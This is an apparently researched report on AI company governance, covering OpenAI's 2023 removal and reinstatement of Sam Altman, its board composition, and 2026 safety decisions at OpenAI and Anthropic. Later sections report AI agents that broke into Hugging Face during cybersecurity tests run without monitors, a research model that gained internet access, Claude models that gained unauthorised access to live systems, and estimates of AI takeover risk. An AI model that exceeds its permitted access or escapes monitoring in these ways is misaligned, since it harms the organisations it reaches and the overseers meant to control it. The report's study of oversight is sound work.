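Most communications and public-affairs skill belongs in management, because dealing with governments and journalists is daily work that a director who attends a few meetings a quarter can't do. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all hired senior people to do it.

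The communications staff work for the chief executive, so a board that wants to stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, or dismiss the person who ordered it, can hardly ask them to write the announcement. It needs an outside adviser whom the directors choose and can call without management's permission. The directors should hire this person before there is a dispute, because someone who first hears of a decision on the day of the vote can do little more than edit the wording. The adviser should not be hoping for other work from the company.

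A director's one advantage over an adviser is that she takes part in the discussion while the options are still open. But a board of seven has few seats. An adviser can help directors explain a delay within a few days, but few people could teach them in that time to judge whether a safety test was any good. Anthropic has no safety researcher among its outside directors, so it should fill that gap before it looks for a communications expert. The OpenAI Foundation's board of eleven already has two safety researchers, so it might be worth giving a seat to someone who has spent a career in public affairs and doesn't want a job at the company.

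## What does OpenAI's removal of its chief executive in 2023 show?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023 and four days later agreed to take him back. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him and some good reasons to distrust what he told them. The dismissal failed mainly because nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest investor. The directors also acted hastily and barely explained themselves, which made it much easier for the staff to unite against them.

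Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. He accused it of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had given money to. Several people involved in Altman's dismissal gave sworn testimony in 2025 and 2026, and the court then ruled against Musk, according to KQED's *Musk v. Altman was peak Silicon Valley theatrics*. The lawyers' questions tended to draw out unfavorable testimony about both Altman and the old board, because Musk's lawyers wanted to make Altman look dishonest and OpenAI's wanted to make the board look careless.

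### The six directors

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, but three left by the summer. Reid Hoffman, an investor, had co-founded a competing AI company. Shivon Zilis, a technology executive with close ties to Musk, resigned shortly before he announced his own AI company. Will Hurd, a former congressman, ran for president. Six directors remained:

- Greg Brockman, the chair, who was OpenAI's president and had been technology chief of the payments company Stripe
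- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a co-founder
- Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018
- Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The first three were insiders and the other three were outside directors. All six understood technology, but none had made a career in law, corporate governance, risk management, government or public relations. Only Toner gets the code for AI safety research, and that is debatable because she mostly studied policy. Sutskever had recently started leading a team working on the safety of future models, but he had spent most of his career building models.

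The three departures mattered at least as much as the skills of the directors who stayed. The four directors who voted against Altman were a majority of the six-member board, but they would have needed a fifth vote on a board of nine. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

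### Why four directors stopped trusting Altman

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Toner learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that she wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis, who was still a director then, said the whole board had voiced extreme concern (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

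The directors found out about Altman's role in OpenAI's startup fund almost by accident, according to Toner's account, quoted by Heath (2026) in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. Some investors and founders asked D'Angelo over dinner how the fund worked. He emailed the board to find out, and the replies revealed that Altman owned it. This troubled Toner because Altman counted as an independent director, which at OpenAI then meant having no financial interest in the company.

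Altman testified that he had never received money from the fund and had held the position temporarily, for tax reasons (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). His testimony answers the suspicion that he profited from the fund, but it doesn't explain why the directors had to hear about it through a dinner conversation.

In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo leave because of a conflict of interest. Quora had a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner thought this was an excuse, since the board had agreed to object only to directors closely involved with companies that trained competing models. She believed the real reason was that D'Angelo had begun to take his oversight duties more seriously.

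The board also couldn't agree on new members. It considered four AI safety experts, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner recalled that Altman dragged his feet and usually proposed people from commercial startups instead. This was partly an argument about votes, since another outside director could have helped the others overrule him. (Christiano finally joined the board in 2026.)

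Toner also testified that Altman had wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. A director who had just received that much money from the chief executive would have found it awkward to vote against him.

In her own deposition, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman. Three of them involved the safety board, an internal body, shared with Microsoft, that reviewed new models before release:

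- Altman's delay in adding an AI safety expert to OpenAI's board
- his statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose that a version of GPT-4 had been on test in India without the safety board's review
- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release
- his claim, which McCauley said was false, that she thought Toner should leave the board
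- his claim that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, didn't need the safety board's review

The claim about Toner followed an article she published in October 2023. Sutskever remembered it as criticising OpenAI and praising Anthropic, and found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write. At one point he supported removing her from the board, but a few weeks after the article was published he voted with her to remove Altman.

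### How strong was the evidence?

Much of the material came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. In September 2022 she had given Altman a written list of complaints, including that constant changes of priority were causing chaos. She later passed screenshots and other documents to Sutskever, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

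The outside directors then asked Sutskever to put the evidence together. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner in a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not tell Altman about the discussions, fearing that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

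When questioned about the memo two years later, Sutskever admitted that much of it was second-hand. He had written that Altman was pushed out of the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't ask Brockman about a claim that Stripe had essentially fired him. In the memo, Sutskever suggested several people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not recall discussing this with the other directors.

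He had also relied on Murati for the story about the lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo. He said that, in hindsight, he hadn't known whether the model had gone through the safety board or what Altman had wanted. Murati has since supported part of the story under oath. According to Futurism, she testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review, and that she didn't believe he was telling the truth. The directors may therefore have been right about this incident, but they hadn't investigated it enough to prove it.

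The directors consulted very few people. Toner testified that they didn't ask Altman or Brockman for their side, look at either man's personnel file, or seek the views of Microsoft, other investors or customers (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). They did take legal advice, which Sutskever told the court "wasn't very good".

### From the dismissal to Altman's return

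On Thursday 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told him the next day. Altman testified that they would say only that he hadn't been consistently candid. He warned them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop.

OpenAI's public statement (2023) gave the same reason, without examples. It said that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board in its responsibilities, and that the board had lost confidence in him. It also said that Brockman would no longer chair the board but would stay at the company as president. Brockman quit the same day, and three colleagues followed, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

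OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner answered that allowing that could be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit meant to benefit humanity could defensibly take that view, since the company was only a means to that end, but it was a terrible thing to tell people who were afraid for their jobs.

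Over the weekend the board explored a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner described the merger less enthusiastically, as one option worth considering among several difficult ones. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

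Accounts differ on how firm the directors were. According to the Daily Journal, Altman told the court that the morning after they dismissed him, they asked him to come back. In a text to Murati that weekend, he wrote that they had been "saying all weekend" they wanted him back. But on Sunday the board publicly called its decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and replaced Murati, who by then wanted Altman to return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. The directors were probably willing to discuss terms for Altman's return but never agreed on them among themselves. Altman's texts mention D'Angelo trying to get the others to accept one arrangement.

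Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered to hire every OpenAI employee into a new unit under Altman and Brockman. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati was the first to sign, and by Monday morning Sutskever had signed too. On 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but did not immediately return to the board.

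### Was the dismissal about safety?

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, according to OpenAI (2023). The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024.

OpenAI's summary of the review attributes the removal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. It says the board's public statement accurately described its decision and reasons, but that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also says they were entitled to dismiss him, though his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had found the directors acted in good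 faith.

According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This is hard to reconcile with McCauley's testimony, in which four of the six incidents concerned safety reviews or the search for a safety expert. But Toner said the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty, not on any one event. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

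The accounts are consistent if the directors thought Altman was giving them unreliable information about how OpenAI checked for danger, but didn't think any particular product was dangerous. Toner's view of the technology makes this more plausible. She compared making AI models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe. A director who believes that has to rely heavily on management's honesty.

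David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about it. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If that is right, OpenAI's summary separates trust from safety too sharply.

Zilis testified that her greatest worry about the whole affair was that the law firm hadn't told the public what really happened. The two directors who oversaw the law firm's review had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so a finding against him would have undermined the arrangement that gave them their seats. Sutskever, however, knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The best way to settle the matter would be to publish the full report, with names removed if necessary.

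### Did inexperience defeat the directors?

If inexperience was the cause, the directors should have made mistakes that a more practised board would avoid, and lost support because of them. Sutskever told the lawyers that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear account of what Altman had failed to be candid about.

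Choosing Murati as interim chief executive was probably the board's worst mistake. Her concerns had helped persuade the directors to act, but they hadn't made sure she would say so in public. Toner said Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in it. Murati didn't want to serve unless the board could legitimise its decision, while Toner thought that only Murati could do that.

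A public-affairs adviser would probably have noticed this problem in advance and pressed the directors for examples to give the staff. Without examples, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors many of them had rarely met. The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati, since the details would have pointed to her as the source.

Some of the haste and secrecy was deliberate, though. Sutskever thought Altman would stop the process if he learned of it, and Altman had already tried to remove one director. A longer inquiry with more interviews would have been fairer and more convincing, but also more likely to leak.

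It is also unclear which kind of experience would have helped. D'Angelo had run a company for years and still supported removing Altman. Sutskever worked with OpenAI's researchers every day, yet he hadn't expected the employees "to feel strongly either way", and their reaction decided the outcome.

Better communication might have won over employees who knew nothing of the evidence, but Murati and Sutskever knew it best and still signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Murati said the board hadn't followed a process that could be trusted, so the directors may have lost her support because of their mistakes, but Sutskever signed for a different reason.

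### Did the directors know too little?

OpenAI's directors clearly learned of ChatGPT and the startup fund late or by chance, as would be expected if management had kept them uninformed. If management did keep them uninformed, that should also have affected their actions. Toner described a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

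Altman denied deceiving the board. He attributed the dispute to misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026) reports, and he doubted that his lack of candour was the full reason for his dismissal. His explanation can account for some incidents, such as the fund, but it is less convincing for all of them, because Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever all gave sworn accounts of dishonesty. However, the four had talked to each other, and Sutskever's account relied heavily on Murati's.

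Sutskever is harder to dismiss as biased because he had a strong financial reason to protect OpenAI. At the trial he valued his shares at about $7 billion, and he had earlier said OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. He still stood by his view that executives under Altman had lacked correct information.

The directors' lack of information explains Altman's dismissal better than his reinstatement, since nobody produced evidence that cleared him during the five days between the two. It did weaken their case, because they were relying on one executive's screenshots and couldn't investigate openly. But they also failed to use the information they had, including the memo's list of people to interview.

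The directors didn't know how loyal the staff were to Altman, and this gap in their knowledge hurt them most. Altman hadn't hidden it, and they could have learned it by spending more time with employees. But Sutskever remembered seeing McCauley at the office only about as often as the board met, and Toner apparently lived at least partly in Washington.

### Could any directors have held out?

Sutskever's testimony closely fits the view that employees and investors decided the outcome, and that the board gave in to threats without changing its opinion of Altman. Asked why he stopped supporting the dismissal, he said he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". He did not say he had been wrong about Altman, and in 2026 he still described Altman's conduct as unhelpful to building safe AI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

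Employees had a financial reason to want the crisis to end quickly. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire them, Lightcap estimated that paying them for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion if Sutskever's were included. Sutskever said he wasn't worried about losing his. Many others may have signed the public letter out of loyalty to Altman or for fear of being left behind, and we can't tell from the letter which of these motives they had.

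Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because everyone now had somewhere to go. Nadella testified that he had feared Altman and Brockman would start a new company, and that he wanted to "hang onto the band". Microsoft could also have continued much of OpenAI's work. A filing by Musk's lawyers describes a 2023 agreement that gave Microsoft rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Nadella had said publicly that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He told the court that he was reassuring customers, but Zilis took the remark as a claim of complete control and found it terrifying.

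Neither the staff nor Microsoft had the legal power to remove any director. The four directors could have kept their seats and let the staff leave. But they would then have governed a nearly empty organisation while Altman's team built similar models at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who cared only about safety therefore had good reason to give in.

A board might still have won. Some of the employees who threatened in the letter to leave might have stayed, and the employees might have split if Murati had defended the decision on the first day. The directors also negotiated terms that kept Altman off the board until the investigation ended and let one of the people who had dismissed him remain a director.

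Boeing's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2019 and didn't have to take him back. They hardly needed to explain the decision after two fatal crashes, and no other company had offered to hire Boeing's entire workforce. OpenAI's directors did need to explain their decision, and Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees. The power of the employees and Microsoft therefore seems the best explanation for the chief executive's reinstatement, while the directors' inexperience helps explain why opposition formed so quickly and so few people defended them.

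More AI safety expertise on the board would have changed little that weekend. Another safety researcher might have strengthened the case against Altman but couldn't have stopped the staff from leaving. A lawyer or an experienced chair would probably have made more difference by insisting on a proper inquiry and a successor ready to defend the decision.

### How the replacement board differed

The new board initially consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. In March 2024, when the investigation ended, OpenAI added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, and Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI said the three women had experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation.

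The following counts apply the same coding rule as before.

| Code | November 2023 (6 directors) | March 2024 (7 directors) |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | 3 | 1 |
| Outside | 3 | 6 |
| AI safety research | 1 | 0 |
| Other technical work | 3 | 3 |
| Risk management, strict | 0 | 0 |
| Corporate governance or law | 0 | 1 |
| Finance | 0 | 0 |
| Government or security | 0 | 1 |
| Strategic communication, strict | 0 | 0 |
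| Strategic communication, broad | 0 | 1 |
| Running another company or institution | 3 | 6 |

The board gained a lawyer, a former US Treasury secretary, and people who had run large organisations. It lost its only safety researcher and didn't have another until Zico Kolter joined in August 2024. Neither the old board nor the new one included anyone with a career in public relations, even though poor communication was one of the clearest failures of the dismissal.

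Scott Bickley, an industry analyst quoted by CIO Dive, expected many business customers to see the new board as more competent. He said the appointments should reassure technology executives that "adults are now running the company". The new board also adopted governance guidelines, a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. These changes were useful because a hotline could give directors a source other than one executive's screenshots, and a clear conflicts policy might have prevented the argument over the startup fund.

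The less flattering reading is that OpenAI replaced directors who had opposed Altman with people he could work with. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors didn't have "the same kind of safety experience". McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed Taylor for the board before the crisis. She recalled Taylor saying that he had known Altman for a long time, so he seems to have been open about it.

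Microsoft had some influence too. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors during the negotiations over Altman's return. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. He described their input as suggestions, but the board had just seen how much damage Microsoft could do by hiring OpenAI's staff.

Both readings could be true. The new directors were better equipped to run a fair investigation or choose a successor. They also knew what had happened to the last directors who dismissed Altman, which would give them reason to hesitate before dismissing him themselves. D'Angelo is a partial exception, since he voted for the dismissal and kept his seat.

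Taylor testified in 2026 that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". Altman may have become more open, or he may have found it easier to be open with a friendlier board, as Adams and Ferreira's model would predict. The new directors may also have looked less hard for things he hadn't told them. Taylor's testimony doesn't show which explanation is right, and as one of those directors, he would be poorly placed to recognize the third.

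## What do decisions at AI developers since 2024 show?

A board committee at OpenAI has delayed some releases, and Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the company to limit one. But no public evidence shows that a director's expertise changed the outcome of a major safety decision. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause all have plausible explanations that don't depend on who was on the board.

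### Two delayed releases at OpenAI

In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay". He said that it had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony in a review of how OpenAI has kept its promises to the attorneys general.

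This is the best evidence so far that the committee's power is real. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a convincing account of such a power needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. Kolter gave a number, but OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why.

Management may have agreed to the two formal delays because it already had doubts about the models. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it asks only for short delays. The committee could also have more influence than two formal delays suggest, because staff who expect hard questions may hold back a weak report until they have fixed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. The many informal delays are closer to that measure than the two formal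 ones.

Kolter was probably the committee's only AI safety researcher at the time, so the delays suggest that one specialist can matter in the right position. Unlike the lone experts in the laboratory experiments, he chaired the committee and could ask for more data without first winning an argument.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. If the claim is right, the launch also broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. What the SSC knew about the launch isn't public, and this could have been one of the releases it delayed.

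### Who could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI's most serious safety failure in 2026 arose from cybersecurity tests rather than a release, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the timeline in Not For Private Gain's review, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. The agents then spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

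OpenAI's staff made these decisions. It is not known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. A safety researcher who had heard about the events of 27 June might have wanted to stop the test, but that is easy to say in hindsight, and the responders who thought it could continue were specialists too. OpenAI also ran these tests without its usual monitors, which would have checked the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. A director could have found this gap by asking which tests the monitors covered.

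OpenAI has since said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident. This is a sensible but awkward use of the committee, because the investigation should cover what the committee itself knew.

### The August pause and the release of Astra

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned training run. The two main reasons it gave were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

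The announcement doesn't mention the board or the SSC. They may have pressed for the pause, but OpenAI had enough other reasons to do it. It had just had an embarrassing accident, and its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, already required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, even one it didn't plan to release.

The new procedures gave employees the job of stopping dangerous activity. OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. That would be a large expense for public relations alone, so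 OpenAI seems to have taken the problem seriously.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and the company released the model within days. The SSC has the final say on such releases, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). The committee therefore presumably accepted the safeguards for OpenAI's most dangerous model yet.

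It had no agreed standard to judge them by. The *Preparedness Framework* didn't specify safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without updating the framework, and was improvising the protections. The framework dated from April 2025, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year.

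The SSC's members share some responsibility for this, since they oversee OpenAI leadership's decisions under the framework. If none of them asked in advance what protections a Critical model would need, that was a serious lapse. OpenAI did publish a second policy in May 2026, the "Frontier Governance Framework", to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the first, partly because it doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping development when a model becomes too dangerous.

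### Did Paul Christiano keep his government job?

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September, about a week after Astra's release. His appointment is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a developer adds an AI safety specialist to its board. His other work at the time is relevant to judging his independence.

Press accounts conflict on whether Paul Christiano still works for the US government. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), a Chinese report, describes him as the current head of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. It says he will keep a post at the Commerce Department, the center's parent. Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, describes his government work as a past job and calls him head of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he founded.

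According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he stayed on as a senior technical adviser. The announcement is a better source than the other two because the Foundation had to agree the terms with him. So he kept a government job in September but wasn't running the center. He may have left by November, or Patel may have omitted an advisory role.

His promise to stay out of the government's model evaluations removes the worst conflict of interest, which would have been testing OpenAI's models for the government while helping to oversee the company. But it also prevents one of the government's best-qualified people from evaluating models for it, even those of other companies.

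### Can anything be traced to Christiano's appointment?

Christiano wrote that he was joining because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He said his decision neither endorsed nor criticised its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all developers by behaviour and results they can verify. By that standard, his effect should also be judged by what OpenAI does.

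He asked developers to improve their safeguards, slow development when necessary, share evidence about risks and work towards common standards. OpenAI took some steps on all four over the next three months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This one covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models.

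The November rules also require frontier training to run without live internet access. OpenAI now reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. No committee of part-time directors could react that fast, but directors can influence such a system by deciding in advance what should trigger it and who may give the order.

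All of these measures have other likely sources, as do two more that OpenAI announced in the same period:

| Measure after Christiano joined | Another likely source |
|---|---|
| Second pause, from 20 September | The August pause, and a new security failure |
| Guidelines for safety cases, 28 September | OpenAI staff who were already working on them |
| Outside assessors working inside OpenAI, 16 November | A proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which Sam Altman accepted |
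| Offline training and faster halts, 18 November | The network isolation and monitoring announced in August |

OpenAI's embedded assessors come from four research groups, including Apollo Research and METR, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. Because they work on site and OpenAI doesn't employ them, they could be more useful to the Safety and Security Committee than another director, if they can report to it directly.

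The second pause came eleven days after Christiano joined and was broader than the first, but this is weak evidence that he made the committee more cautious. A second escape within months would worry any company, and a new director with another job could hardly have redesigned OpenAI's procedures in eleven days. The July incident probably prompted both the new rules and the search for a safety specialist that led to his appointment.

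A better test is whether OpenAI did something that Christiano wanted and its management didn't. In November he told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research from theft. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and overtake it. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's estimate that securing the research would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people shared his view. Nothing OpenAI had published by early December suggests that it had followed his advice.

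Christiano's estimates of the danger have also risen. In September he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4%. By November he thought the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, and Constantin reports that he pointed to public evidence, such as the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had recently produced, though he may also have seen alarming things inside OpenAI as a committee member. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, notes that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same dangers ten years earlier.

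He also told Patel that "our risk assessment and governance" were probably not mature enough to notice when AI development was going wrong, or to respond properly. He seems to have meant the whole industry, but he helps to govern one of its leading companies.

In 2023, Helen Toner's mild criticism of OpenAI in an academic article led some of her colleagues to discuss removing her from the board. Christiano later said much harsher things on a popular podcast and remained a director. The present board may be more tolerant of dissent. It may also have had little choice but to keep him, because the Foundation had publicly said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions, and removing him would have looked terrible.

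Three months is too short to conclude that Christiano has made no difference. His main contribution might be asking a question that leads staff to repeat a test, and outsiders would not hear about that unless someone testified about it, as Kolter did.

### How well has OpenAI kept its promises?

Not For Private Gain's review examined 20 of the promises OpenAI made to California and Delaware when it restructured. It appeared in September 2026, before Christiano's appointment.

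| Verdict | Promises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation's power to appoint directors; the SSC's power to require delays |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Ignoring profit in safety decisions; resources for the Foundation; independent directors |
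| Uncertain | 1 | Committees made up only of independent directors |
| Too early to tell | 2 | A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board; a yearly public report |

Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, so its assessment is unlikely to be biased in OpenAI's favor. It confirmed only a quarter of the promises, mostly because OpenAI publishes so little. It calls for OpenAI to release the document that defines the Safety and Security Committee's authority and to explain which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. Without this information, outsiders can't tell how far the committee's approval rights extend.

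The evidence for the three potential breaches isn't equally convincing. The review cites the Hugging Face incident and others like it as evidence that OpenAI may be considering profit in safety decisions, but a company that cared only about its mission could also have a serious accident. The concern about independence is more specific. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two bank chief executives who joined in July, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Both have a business relationship to protect, though that doesn't necessarily mean they want OpenAI to take more risks.

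The complaint about resources matters most for the value of expertise. The review found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee the company, though it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers on the Foundation's staff, so he may not have meant to deny its oversight role. Still, Kolter and Christiano seem to have no staff of their own, so however expert they are, they have to check the company's work in their spare time or rely on its employees to do it.

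### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy the commitment to pause on its own. Under the previous version, the board had to approve the policy and the company consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust about changes. If Anthropic followed those rules, this is a rare case in which its directors must have voted on a major safety question. Their individual votes and the trustees' advice are not public.

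The board's only safety specialist was Dario Amodei, and the promise restrained his own company. But another specialist might have voted the same way, because the dispute is more about whether one company should stop while others continue than about how dangerous AI is.

The argument for dropping the promise, which Rosenbacke and colleagues put well, is that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. In September, Amodei wrote that the whole industry must slow down, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. According to Mowshowitz, the company's October prospectus takes the same position, that Anthropic will let the evaluators in but anything further must also apply to its competitors. US law requires a majority of directors to sign such a filing, so most of Anthropic's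 board signed it.

The argument against is that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing hurts its business. OpenAI paused alone twice in 2026 and remained one of the leading developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said the decision hurt it competitively. But each pause lasted about two weeks, and a year-long pause might have set it back more. Anthropic could have kept a promise to make short pauses and dropped only the promise to make longer ones.

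On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The statement's organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. Anthropic argues in its prospectus, as Mowshowitz summarises it, that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. That may be true, but it is as much a reason to worry about the industry as a defence of Anthropic.

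The trustees are not known to have replaced any director over the February decision. They may have agreed with it or wanted to avoid a fight with the founders.

Pressure can also come from a competitor's accident. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems. The search was a good decision, but OpenAI's disclosure is enough to explain it, and Anthropic's board had no known part in it.

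### Did the trustees limit the release of Mythos?

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's trustees encouraged a limited release of the company's Mythos model. If so, they influenced a decision they have no vote on, which is evidence against the view that the Trust is powerless. They may have succeeded because they could appoint most of the board, or because they gave good advice.

But management may already have wanted a limited release, since Anthropic would suffer if customers misused a powerful model. The report would be much stronger evidence of the trustees' influence if they had changed the managers' minds, and nothing public shows that they did.

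The Trust has apparently had no AI safety researcher since Christiano left in 2024, so this case isn't evidence for the value of safety specialists either. If the trustees did change the decision, they did so with experience of charities, law and national security, and perhaps with advice from Anthropic's staff.

### Have boards without safety specialists stepped in?

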